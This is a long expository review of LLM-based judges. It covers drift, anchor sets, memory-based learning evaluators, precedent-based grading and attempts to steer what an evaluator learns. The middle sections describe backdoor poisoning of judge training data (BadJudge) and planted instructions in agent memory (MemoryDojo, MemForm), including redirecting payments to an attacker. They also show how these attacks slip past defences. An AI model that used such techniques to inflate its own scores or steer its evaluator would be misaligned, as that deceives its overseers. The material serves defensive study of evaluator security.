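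A small fixed list of human-graded cases can check a learned judge. The list can be short because it only has to show whether the judge still grades familiar cases as before, not cover everything the product might do. The product can't learn to game these cases as long as nobody uses them to train it. But if the cases are public and a later judge trains on the human grades, they could become less useful, as SWE-bench did.

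### Checking a planned upgrade

Zhang and Yang describe a check for a team to run before it switches judges. It takes about 200 gradings and uses 48 anchors, including 12 sound proposals and 12 flawed ones. Under their rules, the team rejects the new judge if it gives more than half the anchors the same score or barely separates the sound proposals from the flawed ones. If the old and new judges' rankings agree less with each other than each judge's rankings do when it repeats the grading, the team rescores its old work or keeps the old judge. Otherwise, if the judges disagree on whether more than 10% of the anchors pass, the team adjusts the scores.

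The researchers settled on these thresholds after seeing some of their results. They then tested the thresholds for separation and pass/fail disagreement on an upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which made the judge stricter. Following the check meant adjusting the scores, which reduced pass/fail disagreement on 220 other proposals from 33% to 19%. Under their ranking test, though, they would have had to rescore, because the two versions' rankings agreed less with each other (0.85) than with themselves (0.89 and 0.92). All four upgrades they compared this way failed the test, so upgrades that only move the origin may be rare.

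### What anchors miss

The change in scores measured on the anchors can be larger or smaller than the change across the wider pool of work. Gemma's new version was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on the pool. For GPT, the change was smaller on the anchors (0.45) than on the pool (0.73), and the two versions gave different pass decisions on 12.5% of the anchor proposals but 33% of those in the pool.

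Adjusting scores with unsuitable anchors can do harm. The old Gemma had scored every anchor between 6 and 8, so the anchors contained little information about the rest of the scale. A formula that Zhang and Yang fitted to 24 of these anchors increased the average gap on other proposals from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations.

More anchors help up to a point. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, re-scoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, but the smallest, a shift of 19 points out of 1,000, needed about 100. The study also used human-scored essays to correct a very strict judge that had wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Correcting it with 100 anchors cut wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, because subtracting a judge's average severity can't fix its mistakes about particular essays.

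General anchor sets can easily miss some changes. For example, a judge may become stricter only about replies on one topic, which few anchors cover. If the judge and the product change together, the method in *Who Drifted* reports only the judge's change, because the product's scores are no longer reliable. A judge can also become less reliable without changing. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to describe a fixed judge that agrees less with people because users have started to send different kinds of cases. Old anchors would not reveal this problem, because the judge still grades them as before.

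Human labels aren't perfectly stable either. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Their ratings were only moderately consistent (reliability was 0.59, where 1 is perfect). One person's rating would have had to move by 4.4 points out of 10 before anyone could be confident it reflected a real change of mind. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, which could be chance.

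Zhang and colleagues also fitted an AI evaluator to the first set of ratings and used it to choose new ideas for the same researchers. The new ideas seemed better, but the improvement disappeared once the team corrected for how each person's rating of the repeated idea had changed. An anchor label should therefore average several people's ratings where possible. People also need to relabel the anchors from time to time and set a new baseline for the judge each time.

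## Judges that remember earlier cases

A judge that carries lessons from one case to the next can also change while its model, rubric and provider stay the same. Learning While Evaluating is the most literal example of an evaluator that learns from experience. Jwa and colleagues gave a judge a running text of advice without retraining the model, so everything the judge learns is in the text, where a person can read it.

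### How the judge learns

In the experiments, each case is a picture, a question about it and two answers, and the judge has to pick the better answer. The running text serves as a standing prompt. At the start it contains no advice, only an instruction to write grading criteria for whatever case comes next. One model, gpt-4.1 in the main experiments, then carries out every step:

1. It reads the standing prompt and the new case, and writes criteria and grading steps for that case.
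2. It follows them and picks an answer.
3. It reviews its own verdict, rates it from 1 to 5, states whether it is confident, and writes one to three tips for future grading.
4. After every four cases, it uses the tips to rewrite the standing prompt.

If the prompt exceeds 10,000 characters, the model condenses it to about half its length. The instructions call for general tips. One rewrite, for instance, added advice on how to weigh errors when both answers contain some.

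Learning from every case takes a lot of computation, so Jwa and colleagues also built a selective version. It first grades each pair of answers twice with a fixed prompt, swapping their order the second time. If the verdicts agree, the judge keeps the result and does not learn from that case. Only pairs with conflicting verdicts go through the four steps.

### Gains on one benchmark, losses on another

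The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks with known right answers. Cost is the amount of text the model reads and writes, relative to the amount with a fixed prompt. The last row is TextGrad, an existing method that tunes a prompt on a few labelled cases and then freezes it.

| Method | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 62.9% | 80.8% | 1.0 |
| New criteria for each case, no learning | 66.1% | 81.5% | 2.5 |
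| Learning from every case | 74.5% | 79.9% | 10.9 |
| Learning from inconsistent cases only | 67.6% | 83.6% | 3.9 |
| Prompt tuned on labelled cases, then frozen | 73.0% | 82.1% | 4.4 |

Writing new criteria for each case helped a little on both benchmarks, even without memory. Learning from every case then raised the score on the first benchmark by 8.4 points but lowered it on the second by 1.6. Learning selectively beat the fixed prompt on both, at about a third of the cost of learning from every case.

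TextGrad also improved both scores, using only 20 labelled cases for the first benchmark and 40 for the second. A few labels, used once, therefore helped about as much as experience from more than a thousand unlabelled cases. The selective version did better on a stricter measure, which counts a case only if the judge is right in both orders. It scored 64.8% and 80.8%, against 61.5% and 74.1% for TextGrad.

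The selective version never revisits a verdict that stayed the same when the answers swapped places, which limits its accuracy. On VL-RewardBench, 340 of the 1,247 verdicts were the same in both orders and wrong, so the judge could not have scored above 72.7% even if it had settled every conflicting case correctly. Learning from every case exceeded that limit because it regraded the consistent cases too. When Jwa and colleagues applied it to the consistent cases alone, the number of correct verdicts rose from 659 to 733 out of 999 on this benchmark but fell from 746 to 730 out of 863 on the other. The judge received the same kind of feedback both times, so it could not detect that it was improving on one benchmark and getting worse on the other.

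The selective version also helped other models, but by very different amounts. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.4 points on the first benchmark and 0.7 on the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 47.3% to 70.3% on the first. Its starting score was worse than guessing between two answers, so the fixed prompt probably suited that model badly, and part of the gain may have little to do with experience. Qwen3-VL, an open model, often failed to write usable grading prompts.

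### Feedback without right answers

In the third step, the model checks whether its verdict is well reasoned and follows the criteria, which it wrote itself. It never sees the right answer, so a verdict that faithfully applies a bad criterion can pass the review.

One of the benchmark's cases shows how this could happen. Two answers describe a photograph of friends on a couch in almost the same words, but one adds that there are snacks on the table. With the fixed prompt, gpt-4.1 chose the answer with the snacks because it was more detailed. The other answer is marked correct in the answer key, presumably because the snacks are invented. The selective version got this case right. But a judge that had written "reward detail" into its criteria would choose the answer with the snacks, find in its review that the verdict did reward detail, and perhaps add a tip to look for detail more carefully.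 It would then carry that tip into every later case.

Swapping the order of the answers would not expose this mistake, because a judge that favours detail picks the longer description in either position. The swap detects only verdicts that change with the order, so it misses errors the judge makes consistently. Jwa and colleagues acknowledge that only labels can identify such errors.

A judge's mistake about a whole category can do much more damage than a mistake about one case. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs in which small models learned to answer factual questions or abstain, often with an AI judge providing the reward. If the judge wrongly rewarded a single answer, the model memorised that answer and nothing else changed. But one judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. The model trained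 on that judge's verdicts refused 98% of new questions about such capitals, and its overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the problem.

The comparison is only an analogy, because these models learned through training, whereas Learning While Evaluating writes its lessons down. It suggests that general tips are riskier than notes on single cases, although general tips are also what makes the memory useful. Models can sometimes learn well without labels. Yue and Vance found that a model trained without an answer key did as well as with one when they rewarded the answer that most of its own samples had agreed on before training. That standard stayed fixed during training, while the standing prompt in Learning While Evaluating changes every four cases.

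### The order of cases and the size of batches

Because each lesson affects later grading, Jwa and colleagues ran the cases in three random orders. On VL-RewardBench, the judge that learned from every case scored 71.3%, 74.6% and 77.6%. That 6.3-point gap is more than half of the average gain from learning, although the researchers describe the results as consistent across orders, and scores on the other benchmark stayed within two points. Two teams with the same model and cases could end up with noticeably different judges because they graded the cases in different orders. A team that graded its cases only once would not know whether the order had helped or hurt its judge.

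The selective version's scores varied by less than a point with gpt-4.1, because most of its verdicts came from the fixed prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave contradictory verdicts on more than half the cases and so learned from far more of them, and its scores on the second benchmark ranged from 79.1% to 84.1%.

The batch size also matters. Rewriting the prompt after every case cost the most and did not necessarily give the best accuracy. Rewriting it after every eight cases made the feedback so long that the revisions became unreliable. Batches of four worked best, but Jwa and colleagues could establish this only because they had answer keys, and a team without them would have to accept the number without checking it.

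### Growing a rubric from human ratings

GrowLoop (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a system from the Chinese map company Amap, is designed to grade how human-like a chatbot's conversation is, which people recognise easily but find hard to define. It starts with ratings from three experts, who scored replies as fatal (0), poor (1) or good (2). For training, the researchers chose 50 conversations with four replies each, using only conversations where the experts agreed on every reply.

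An AI agent studied these 200 ratings and drafted two rubrics. One lists flaws that disqualify a reply, such as an invented fact, and the other grades everything else on 18 dimensions. A judge then scored the same replies. Where the judge disagreed with the experts, the agent looked for the fault in the rubric and revised it. To prevent overfitting, an edit had to resolve other disagreements of the same type as well as the one that prompted it. The rubric also had a maximum length, so every addition required a cut.

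In one conversation, a user had rejected the chatbot's attempts to talk for five rounds. The chatbot agreed to stop, then offered to keep the user company quietly. The experts gave this reply a 1 and the judge gave it a 2. The agent traced the disagreement to a criterion that counted anything relevant to the topic as welcome, and changed it to cover only what the user had asked for. The new wording also corrected the score in a similar conversation outside the training set.

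Over ten rounds, the quality rubric's agreement with the experts rose from 65.4% to 86.6%. Lin and colleagues measured this on the replies used to write the rubric, so they also ran a harder test with 178 new conversations. The judge had to decide which of two replies was better or whether they were equally good, and it matched the experts on 78% of 355 pairs, compared with 58% for the best rival methods. On pairs where one reply was clearly better, the lead was only 87% to 85%, so most of the advantage came from recognising ties. GrowLoop had also generated these conversations with the help of its rubric, which probably favoured its own judge.

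The experts were unanimous on only 51% of the new replies. For the rest, GrowLoop requires only that the judge's score be reasonable. That is fair to the experts, who may all have good reasons for disagreeing, but the judge could drift far on nearly half of the replies before any measure of agreement detected it.

GrowLoop changes its test conversations along with its rubric. It replaces weak conversations until four chatbots rank in their expected order by clear margins. Lin and colleagues took this order from public benchmarks and treat it as an outside check on the conversations. But because the conversations are selected to reproduce that ranking, the result is not evidence for it. This selection may also remove conversations in which a generally weaker chatbot really is better.

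When a new kind of failure fits no existing criterion, GrowLoop collects more ratings from the experts, which Learning While Evaluating never does. This should keep errors from building up unnoticed, but the evidence so far covers only one full round. Lin and colleagues leave later rounds to future work, along with frozen anchor sets and rules for returning to an earlier rubric.

### Whether memory helps other judges

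You et al. distinguish three kinds of material that judges store in memory. Some judges keep notes while they work on one case, such as a fact-checker's searches and findings. Others keep pieces of evidence, such as cropped images, to reopen in later steps. Only a few keep experience from finished cases, such as a pool of past failures or a set of templates for writing criticism.

Researchers disagree about how useful memory is. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey from January, says it makes judgements more consistent and lets judges reuse earlier results efficiently. You et al. are more cautious, citing a judge, also called Agent-as-a-Judge, whose developers tested it with and without its various parts. The results suggested that memory helped little and may have spread errors. You et al. also warn that a stored mistake can make a later verdict look well supported, because an earlier record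 appears to back it up. None of their own comparisons between judges isolates the effect of memory, so the best evidence that it helps is still the mixed result from Learning While Evaluating.

### Corrupted training data

Someone who benefits from high scores may also plant mistakes. Research on this is fairly new. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) screened 863 works, reviewed 45 in detail, and found that earlier surveys of AI judges had mostly mentioned security in passing or left it out.

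*BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on a judge's training data. The attacker adds examples that pair a hidden signal, such as a rare word or a particular writing style, with the highest score. The attacker's model then includes the signal in all its answers. The attacker wants the judge to grade everyone else's answers as before, so the judge's scores on an anchor set without the signal would probably look normal.

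The attack's effect depends on what the attacker controls. An attacker who could only publish text that may end up in the training data, and could not choose the scores assigned to that text, raised the model's scores by 20%. An attacker with full control over the data raised them from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5. Corrupting 1% of the training examples could triple a score.

The best defence Tong and colleagues found was to average the parameters of separately trained judges. This cut the attack's success to nearly zero and kept the judge's accuracy. But averaging works only on what a model has learned in training, so it can't remove a misleading sentence from a standing prompt or a store of complaints.

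### Corrupted memories

Two studies from 2026 examine the effects of corrupted memory. Both tested agents that carry out tasks, such as handling email or bank payments, rather than judges.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted a single malicious instruction in something an agent read during one task, then followed the agent through later tasks. They compared five memory systems. Four stored the instruction, at least in part, in almost every run. The fifth, which extracts short facts instead of keeping longer records, stored it in 61% of runs. The agents followed the instruction in 8–21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. When the researchers tailored the instruction to each system, the range rose to 9–46%.

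The instruction could also spread, because an agent that followed it would save a record of doing so, and later tasks could retrieve both the instruction and the record. The researchers suggest that several such memories together make the instruction look like an established requirement.

Ordinary memories offered some protection. When the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, agents followed the tailored instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and with one system they never did. But with the most vulnerable system, agents still followed it at least once in 45% of runs.

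Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, showed that a memory can mislead an agent even if every record in it is genuine. They tested five kinds of interference:

- **Content:** somebody writes a false lesson directly into memory.
- **Evidence:** forged records replace some of the genuine ones that the agent learns from.
- **Scope:** the records are genuine, but they lead the agent to apply a lesson where it doesn't hold.
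- **Selection:** the memory keeps a slanted subset of genuine records.
- **Order:** the agent processes the same genuine records in a different sequence.

An attack counted as successful only if the agent had behaved correctly both without any memory and with an undisturbed memory. On multiple-choice tasks, slanted selection succeeded in 52% to 84% of such cases across six models, and a harmful order succeeded in 37% to 95%.

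Some of these errors can happen without an attacker. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 42.1% of decisions were correct under a deliberately harmful order and 77.5% under a random one, so random ordering alone made more than a fifth of them wrong. The effect of order also depended on how the memory was updated. Restoring the records that selection had removed raised the share of correct decisions from 28.8% to 96.2%, although it also gave the agent more evidence to learn from.

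### When these results would apply to judges

Gaming a judge through its memory would require four conditions. The judge must keep material from earlier cases, the graded party must be able to influence what the judge keeps, that material must come up again in later cases, and it must change the verdict despite the rubric.

Learning While Evaluating meets the first three conditions by design. The model rewrites its standing prompt after reading the recent cases, including the answers it graded, and the new prompt shapes the criteria for every later case. The fourth condition is untested because Jwa and colleagues used benchmark answers, which nobody had written to influence this judge. A standing prompt made of general tips may filter out some planted text, as the memory system that extracts short facts did.

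GrowLoop is harder to influence, because expert ratings determine how its rubric changes. But someone who chose which conversations the experts rated could still slant the rubric, even if every rating was honest. Any customer can write to the lamp shop's complaint store, which makes it easier to influence. The judge could also apply complaints too broadly. If ten customers injured by faulty lamps complained that the replies were too brief, the judge might mark down a brief reply to somebody who only asked about opening hours.

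A judge may be an easier target than a task agent in one respect. For an attack to succeed in *MemoryDojo*, the agent had to take an unwanted action, such as sending invoices to a stranger. A judge would only have to give slightly higher marks, which is probably easier to cause and harder to notice. Planted lessons could also spread in a similar way if the judge stores its verdicts as examples, because one lenient verdict would become a reason for the next.

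### Defences and their limits

*MemForm* tested five defences on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A keyword filter made no difference, cleaning up the stored text lowered the average success rate by 0.3 percentage points, and asking a language model to spot bad memories lowered it by 1.3. The table shows the two that did better: Task Shield, which checks whether an agent's behaviour serves the user's task, and A-MemGuard, which is designed for agents' memories.

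| Interference | No defence | Task Shield | A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 31.7% | 30.3% | 31.7% |
| Evidence | 66.2% | 60.7% | 63.9% |
| Scope | 70.4% | 63.8% | 66.1% |
| Selection | 68.9% | 63.6% | 69.9% |
| Order | 56.8% | 53.0% | 21.4% |

A-MemGuard had the largest average effect, 8.2 points, but nearly all of it came from the attacks on order. Filters can detect little when the records are genuine, because the problem is which records are missing or which came last. Keeping all the original records should help more against slanted selection, as restoring records did in the same study. A judge that condenses its advice and discards the cases behind it can't do this.

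In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) examine how a memory affects an agent's behaviour instead of what it contains. In their example, an agent booking a flight retrieves five memories. One looks suspicious but is harmless, and another looks routine but makes the agent send the payment to an attacker. To find the harmful one, they neutralise one memory at a time and replay the rest of the task. Five memories require five replays, which is too slow while an agent is working, so they run the replays in advance and use the results to train a smaller model to predict which memories will change an agent's behaviour. They report that this model identifies harmful memories accurately.

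A judge might not need the smaller model, because replaying a case means only grading it again. If the lamp shop's judge retrieves five complaints, six gradings, one with all five and one with each complaint left out, would show how much each affects the score. But the method can miss an influence that several complaints share. If three of them push the score the same way, removing any one may change nothing. The method also doesn't show whether an influence is harmful or useful, and the complaint about the electric shock ought to change the score. Nor does it suit Learning While Evaluating, which merges many cases into one standing prompt. There, a team could save every version of the prompt, re-score an anchor set after each rewrite, and go back to the last good version if the scores moved away from the human labels.

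## Judging by precedent: case law as a grading method

Learning While Evaluating condenses its cases into general advice. A grader can also keep the cases and compare new work with them, as common-law courts do with precedents, their earlier decisions on similar facts. This is case-based reasoning, in which a program retrieves similar past cases, decides which apply, adapts their outcome to the new case and stores the new decision. The lamp shop's judge also retrieves past cases, but it can give those complaints any weight, whereas a precedent can settle the verdict.

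### Past decisions against written rules

In *Case Law Grounding*, first posted in 2023, Chen and Zhang (2025) tested whether past decisions guide graders better than written rules do. In one task, graders decided whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities, and the right answers were the moderators' actual decisions. In the other, graders rated the toxicity of social-media posts from 1 to 5, and the right answers were the average ratings of two groups: people who had seen toxic posts but never been the target of one, and people who had been targets.

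The human graders were 35 Reddit users and 60 paid workers from similar backgrounds to the people who had supplied the right answers. Some were given a list of rules, and others were given the 15 past cases that a language model found closest in meaning to the new case. Those given cases marked each one as a precedent or as not applicable. A program then took the most common outcome among the precedents and settled ties by following the closest case. In the automated version, GPT-4 Turbo decided in a separate prompt whether each past case applied.

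| Group whose decisions the graders had to match | Gain over rules, people | Gain over rules, GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: seen, never targeted | 16.7 points | 23.6 points |
| Toxicity: seen and targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

The gains are large, but the human samples were small. The result for people on r/Coronavirus comes from a single batch of ten comments. The comparison also favoured precedents, because they came from the same moderators and raters who supplied the right answers. The rules were more general, and both toxicity groups had the same list. The experiment is good evidence that past decisions contain information that published rules leave out, but it doesn't show that precedents would beat a list written after reading those decisions, as GrowLoop's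 rubric was.

After marking the precedents, people also gave their own verdict, which could differ from the precedents' outcome. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on rules. Most of the benefit seems to have come from letting the chosen precedents determine the outcome, and little from reading them as examples. But on r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe personal conflicts and ask who was in the wrong, free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than verdicts based on rules. Chen and Zhang suspect that precedents helped less there because the moderators tolerate ambiguous comments, but that wouldn't explain why free verdicts did so well.

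### Building a store of cases

A new product has no past decisions to follow. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, describe a way to create some, which they tried out on requests for legal advice:

1. **Collect seed cases.** They gathered 33 questions, many of them from a Reddit community for legal advice. In one, the owner of a mobile-game company that sells its users' data asks what its legal strategy should be.
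2. **Ask experts what matters.** In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of answer would be appropriate, from a refusal to specific advice with facts. For the game company, they wanted to know where it operated and whether any of the players were children, among other things.
3. **Generate variations.** GPT-4 rewrites a seed case several times, changing one of these details. In three versions of the game company's question, its advertisers collect no data, collect data separately, or share what they collect with the company.
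4. **Ask the public.** Paid workers rate how appropriate and how harmful each kind of answer would be, and correct cases that make no sense.

Each finished entry contains a case and a judgement about which answers suit it. Because many entries differ in only one detail, they can show which details change the right answer. They could also be used to test an AI judge. If the public thinks a question needs a different answer when it involves children, a judge that approves the same answer for children and adults has missed that difference.

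Producing cases with this procedure doesn't show that they improve a model's behaviour. Caputo (2026) notes in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, written mostly in 2024, that nobody had yet trained a model on such a collection. Caputo has since begun working with the researchers behind the procedure.

### Agreeing on outcomes without agreeing on principles

The main argument for using cases comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose work Caputo applies to AI. People often agree on how to decide a case while disagreeing about why, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement. Suppose three employees of the lamp shop agree that a reply about an electric shock should fail if it omits the safety warning. One is worried about the customer, another about a lawsuit and the third about the shop's reputation. They can store the verdict without settling which concern matters most, though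 they might have to settle that to write a general principle.

Cases also contain details that principles leave out. If developers tell a model to be fair, it relies on what its training data implied about fairness, whereas examples of fair and unfair decisions narrow the meaning. But vague principles can still work well. Caputo cites an experiment at Anthropic in which a model trained to follow roughly one principle, to do what is good for humanity, detected harm better than a model trained on human feedback. The researchers warned that training on such a broad principle left its meaning to the model.

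A serious objection is that any two cases have countless similarities and differences, so a grader needs some idea of which similarities count. Sunstein accepts this but argues that general principles constrain people even less. His example is *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 US Supreme Court decision that allowed forced sterilisation. On his reading, the court reasoned from a broad principle of public welfare and used analogy only to justify the result. The example also shows that a grader who has already chosen an outcome can usually find an analogy for it.

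In *Case Repositories*, experts choose which similarities between cases matter. Caputo objects that this excludes other people's views, and proposes that the public judge a wide range of generated cases and explain their verdicts, so that the relevant similarities emerge from their answers. But someone or something still has to choose which cases to generate and retrieve. If experts don't, a language model will, using a standard of similarity that the public hasn't approved either.

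### Who pays for precision

Legal scholars distinguish rules, which have definite content before anyone acts, from standards, which get much of their content afterwards. "Refunds within 14 days" is a rule, and "treat customers fairly" is a standard. In an economic analysis, Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, points out that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. If a rule costs $F$ more to create, and judging a case costs $c_r$ under the rule and $c_s$ under the standard, the rule is cheaper overall once the number of cases $n$ satisfies

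$$n > \frac{F}{c_s - c_r}$$

Suppose the lamp shop needs 40 hours to write a good list, and an employee needs one minute to grade a reply with the list but four minutes to decide whether it was fair. The list saves three minutes per reply, so the shop recovers the 40 hours after 800 replies. Rules therefore suit common situations, while rare or varied ones are better judged by a standard.

Precedent leaves the work of settling a point until the first dispute about it. Somebody has to think that case through, but later cases can reuse the answer. AI judges also greatly reduce the effort of judging each case, which weakens the argument for writing rules in advance. Applying precedents can still take more work than applying rules, though. The automated version of *Case Law Grounding* used 15 prompts for each decision, while the version with rules used one.

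Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out beforehand what it requires. A developer can read a ten-item list in a minute, but would have to search a large store of cases to predict a verdict, and might still miss the case that matters.

### How one decision binds the next

*Case Law Grounding* counts precedents as votes. The philosopher John Horty's reason model gives a stricter account of what it means to follow a precedent. Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, sets out its definitions. The facts of a case are a set of factors $X$, each of which favours one side. A decided case $c$ also has an outcome and a reason, the factors on the winning side that the court considered sufficient. The decision ranks the reason above everything on the losing side:

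$$U <_c V \quad \text{if} \quad U \subseteq X \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{reason}(c) \subseteq V$$

Here $U$ is a set of factors favouring the losing side and $V$ is a set favouring the winning side. Later courts may not reverse a ranking already in the store.

Suppose the lamp shop's graders pass or fail each reply. Solving the customer's problem favours a pass, and containing an error favours a fail. The first reply arranges a refund but gets the lamp's name wrong. The grader passes it because it solves the problem, so the store of past cases now ranks "solves the problem" above "contains an error".

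| Reply | Factors for a pass | Factors for a fail | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solves the problem | Error | Passes because it solves the problem |
| 2 | Solves the problem, polite | Error | Must pass |
| 3 | Solves the problem | Error, no safety warning | Open; the grader fails it because of the missing warning |
| 4 | Solves the problem | No safety warning | Must fail |

The grader can't fail reply 2 for the error, since that would rank the error above solving the problem. Reply 3 lacks a safety warning, a factor no grader has weighed before. The grader may therefore pass or fail it, but must base a fail at least partly on the missing warning. Lawyers call this distinguishing a precedent. Once the grader has failed reply 3 for this reason, reply 4 must fail too.

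Not every difference allows a grader to distinguish a precedent. Politeness doesn't matter for reply 2 because it favours the side that was already winning. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) describes how the other side can respond to a difference that does count, by pointing to another factor that cancels it or makes up for a missing one. The reason model doesn't measure how important a difference is, so if a polite reply solves the problem but omits the safety warning, its politeness is enough to reopen the question that reply 3 settled, which few people would find sensible.

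The wording of the reason also matters. If the first grader had written "because it solves the problem and corrects the bill", the decision would bind only in cases where a reply does both. If a grader gives no reason, a cautious reader can apply the precedent only *a fortiori*, to cases at least as strong for the winning side. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains that such a case must have all the factors that supported the outcome and no additional ones against it. A verdict with a short reason can therefore settle many more cases than the same verdict without one, but *Case Law Grounding* doesn't ask graders for reasons.

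Once somebody has labelled the factors, a program can check whether a verdict is consistent with the store. With ten factors on each side, there are more than a million pairs of opposing reasons to compare, but Canavotto proves that at most 300 comparisons are enough for a store of 100 passes and 100 fails. Labelling the factors still takes judgement, and an AI judge that wrongly reports a new factor can avoid following any precedent.

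### Order, selection and gaps

The definitions imply that the order of cases can change the verdicts. Suppose Ana thinks that solving the problem outweighs an error, and Ben thinks the opposite. Each grades one reply, and both replies solve the problem but contain an error. If Ana goes first, she passes hers and Ben must pass his. If Ben goes first, both replies fail. Every later reply with the same two factors gets the same verdict as the first.

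Order wouldn't matter if all graders had the same consistent priorities. But AI judges often disagree with themselves when they grade the same work twice, so a single judge could make both Ana's and Ben's judgments. Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* presents the benefit of this system, in which courts build a shared ranking of reasons one case at a time. Ana and Ben do end up consistent, but whose view prevailed depended only on chance timing.

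The order of cases had no effect in the *Case Law Grounding* experiments because the store of past decisions stayed fixed, which made the method a frozen evaluator. If it stored its own verdicts, it would become an accumulating evaluator, and somebody could change its verdicts by flooding the store with similar cases. Precedents are counted as votes, so nine copies of a bad decision can outweigh a good one. The reason model doesn't have this weakness, because repeating a decision doesn't change the ranking it creates.

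Someone trying to influence the reason model would instead try to get a favourable case decided first. Suppose the company that supplies the lamp shop's reply model wants errors to count for little. It could first submit a reply that solves a difficult problem perfectly but misspells a street name. If the grader passes the reply and the case store records only "contains an error", the decision also protects a reply that gives the wrong voltage. A later grader could avoid this by treating a dangerous error as a new factor, but only if it noticed the difference.

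Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, consider a regulator that sets a standard after seeing how firms behave. The firms' behaviour helps the regulator choose more suitable requirements, but a large firm will act strategically to influence them. Rules set in advance avoid this problem. A precedent system learns from the cases people bring, which can improve its standards but also lets people choose cases strategically to influence them.

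Retrieval can also fail before anyone compares the cases, because cases with similar wording may differ in the ways that matter. A retrieval program may match a complaint about a lamp that shocked a customer with a joke about a shockingly bright lamp. When Chen and Zhang simulated smaller selections of past cases, accuracy was unpredictable with only one or three. Sometimes none of the retrieved cases had the right outcome, so even a perfect grader could not have chosen a suitable precedent. Accuracy stopped improving at about three cases for one group but was still rising at ten for another, and a team without right answers to check against can't tell how many it needs. A policy in training might also learn to word its answers like precedents with good outcomes, though the experiments didn't test this.

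Finally, a store of disputes offers little guidance on anything nobody has disputed, such as the lamp shop's undeserved refunds. If a grader in *Case Law Grounding* finds that none of the retrieved cases applies, the program follows the closest one anyway. The reason model permits either verdict in such cases, which at least makes the gap visible. A team could count these cases and send them to a person. Generated variations, like those in *Case Repositories*, can fill some gaps, but only around the seed cases and along dimensions somebody has thought of.

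### Appeal, overruling and published reasons

Courts have ways to limit these problems. A losing party can appeal to a higher court, some courts can overrule earlier decisions, and published reasons allow others to criticise or distinguish a decision. Legislatures can also overturn a court's interpretation by passing a law.

In *Public Constitutional AI*, the legal scholar Abiri (2024) makes the most court-like proposal for AI. Citizens would help write a constitution for AI models, and anyone who thought a model had violated it could bring a case before an AI Court. The court would publish its rulings and collect them for use in training later models. A model could cite the precedents behind a decision, and people could argue that the precedents didn't apply or had been wrong from the start.

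| Proposal | Appeal | Overruling | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Case Law Grounding* | None | None | Records which precedents the grader chose, but not why |
| *Case Repositories* | None in its four steps | None, though the public can edit generated cases | Experts explain what matters to them |
| *Public Constitutional AI* | People can challenge a model's decision in court | People can argue that a precedent was wrong | The court publishes its rulings |
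| *Alignment as Jurisprudence* | None specified | Public oversight of how models extend precedents, modelled partly on legislatures | People explain their verdicts |

*Case Law Grounding* treats past decisions as reliable, so a moderator's mistake counts as much as a good decision. Its accuracy measure can't reveal this problem, because a grader who repeats the moderators' mistakes scores higher than one who corrects them.

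A store without overruling can also accumulate contradictions. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example in which one precedent requires a decision for the plaintiff and another requires one for the defendant. Canavotto studies a rule that Horty suggested for such stores, under which a decision may not add a new contradiction. She proves that the rule always leaves graders at least one permitted decision. But if the lamp shop's store contains both Ana's verdict and Ben's, later graders can decide the same question either way until somebody overrules one of the verdicts.

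Overruling a precedent takes effect sooner if the judge looks precedents up than if it was trained on them. Abiri acknowledges that developers can't keep retraining a model after its release, so most rulings would affect only later models. If a judge retrieves its precedents from a store, an employee can replace a bad one immediately, but verdicts that relied on it would remain in the store and continue to influence new ones. *Case Law Grounding* records which precedents led to each verdict, so a team that used it could find the affected verdicts and regrade the work.

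## A formal model of steering what the evaluator learns

A company that picks the lamp shop's first precedent also picks part of the standard its own model will later face. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out mathematically when such steering is possible and when it is advantageous. They studied an AI agent that learns its own reward function while acting on it. A reward function assigns a number to every possible course of events, so it does the same job as a grading standard. The results also apply when the policy and the evaluator are separate, because the mathematics depends only on how the policy's actions relate to the standard that is finally learned.

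### Asking one parent

In the paper's example, a child who can't decide between banking and medicine asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Success comes more easily in banking, so the banker standard gives a reward of 10 and the doctor standard gives 1. The child chooses only which parent to ask, and whether that choice matters depends on what the child already believes about the parents.

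| The child's beliefs | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents always agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
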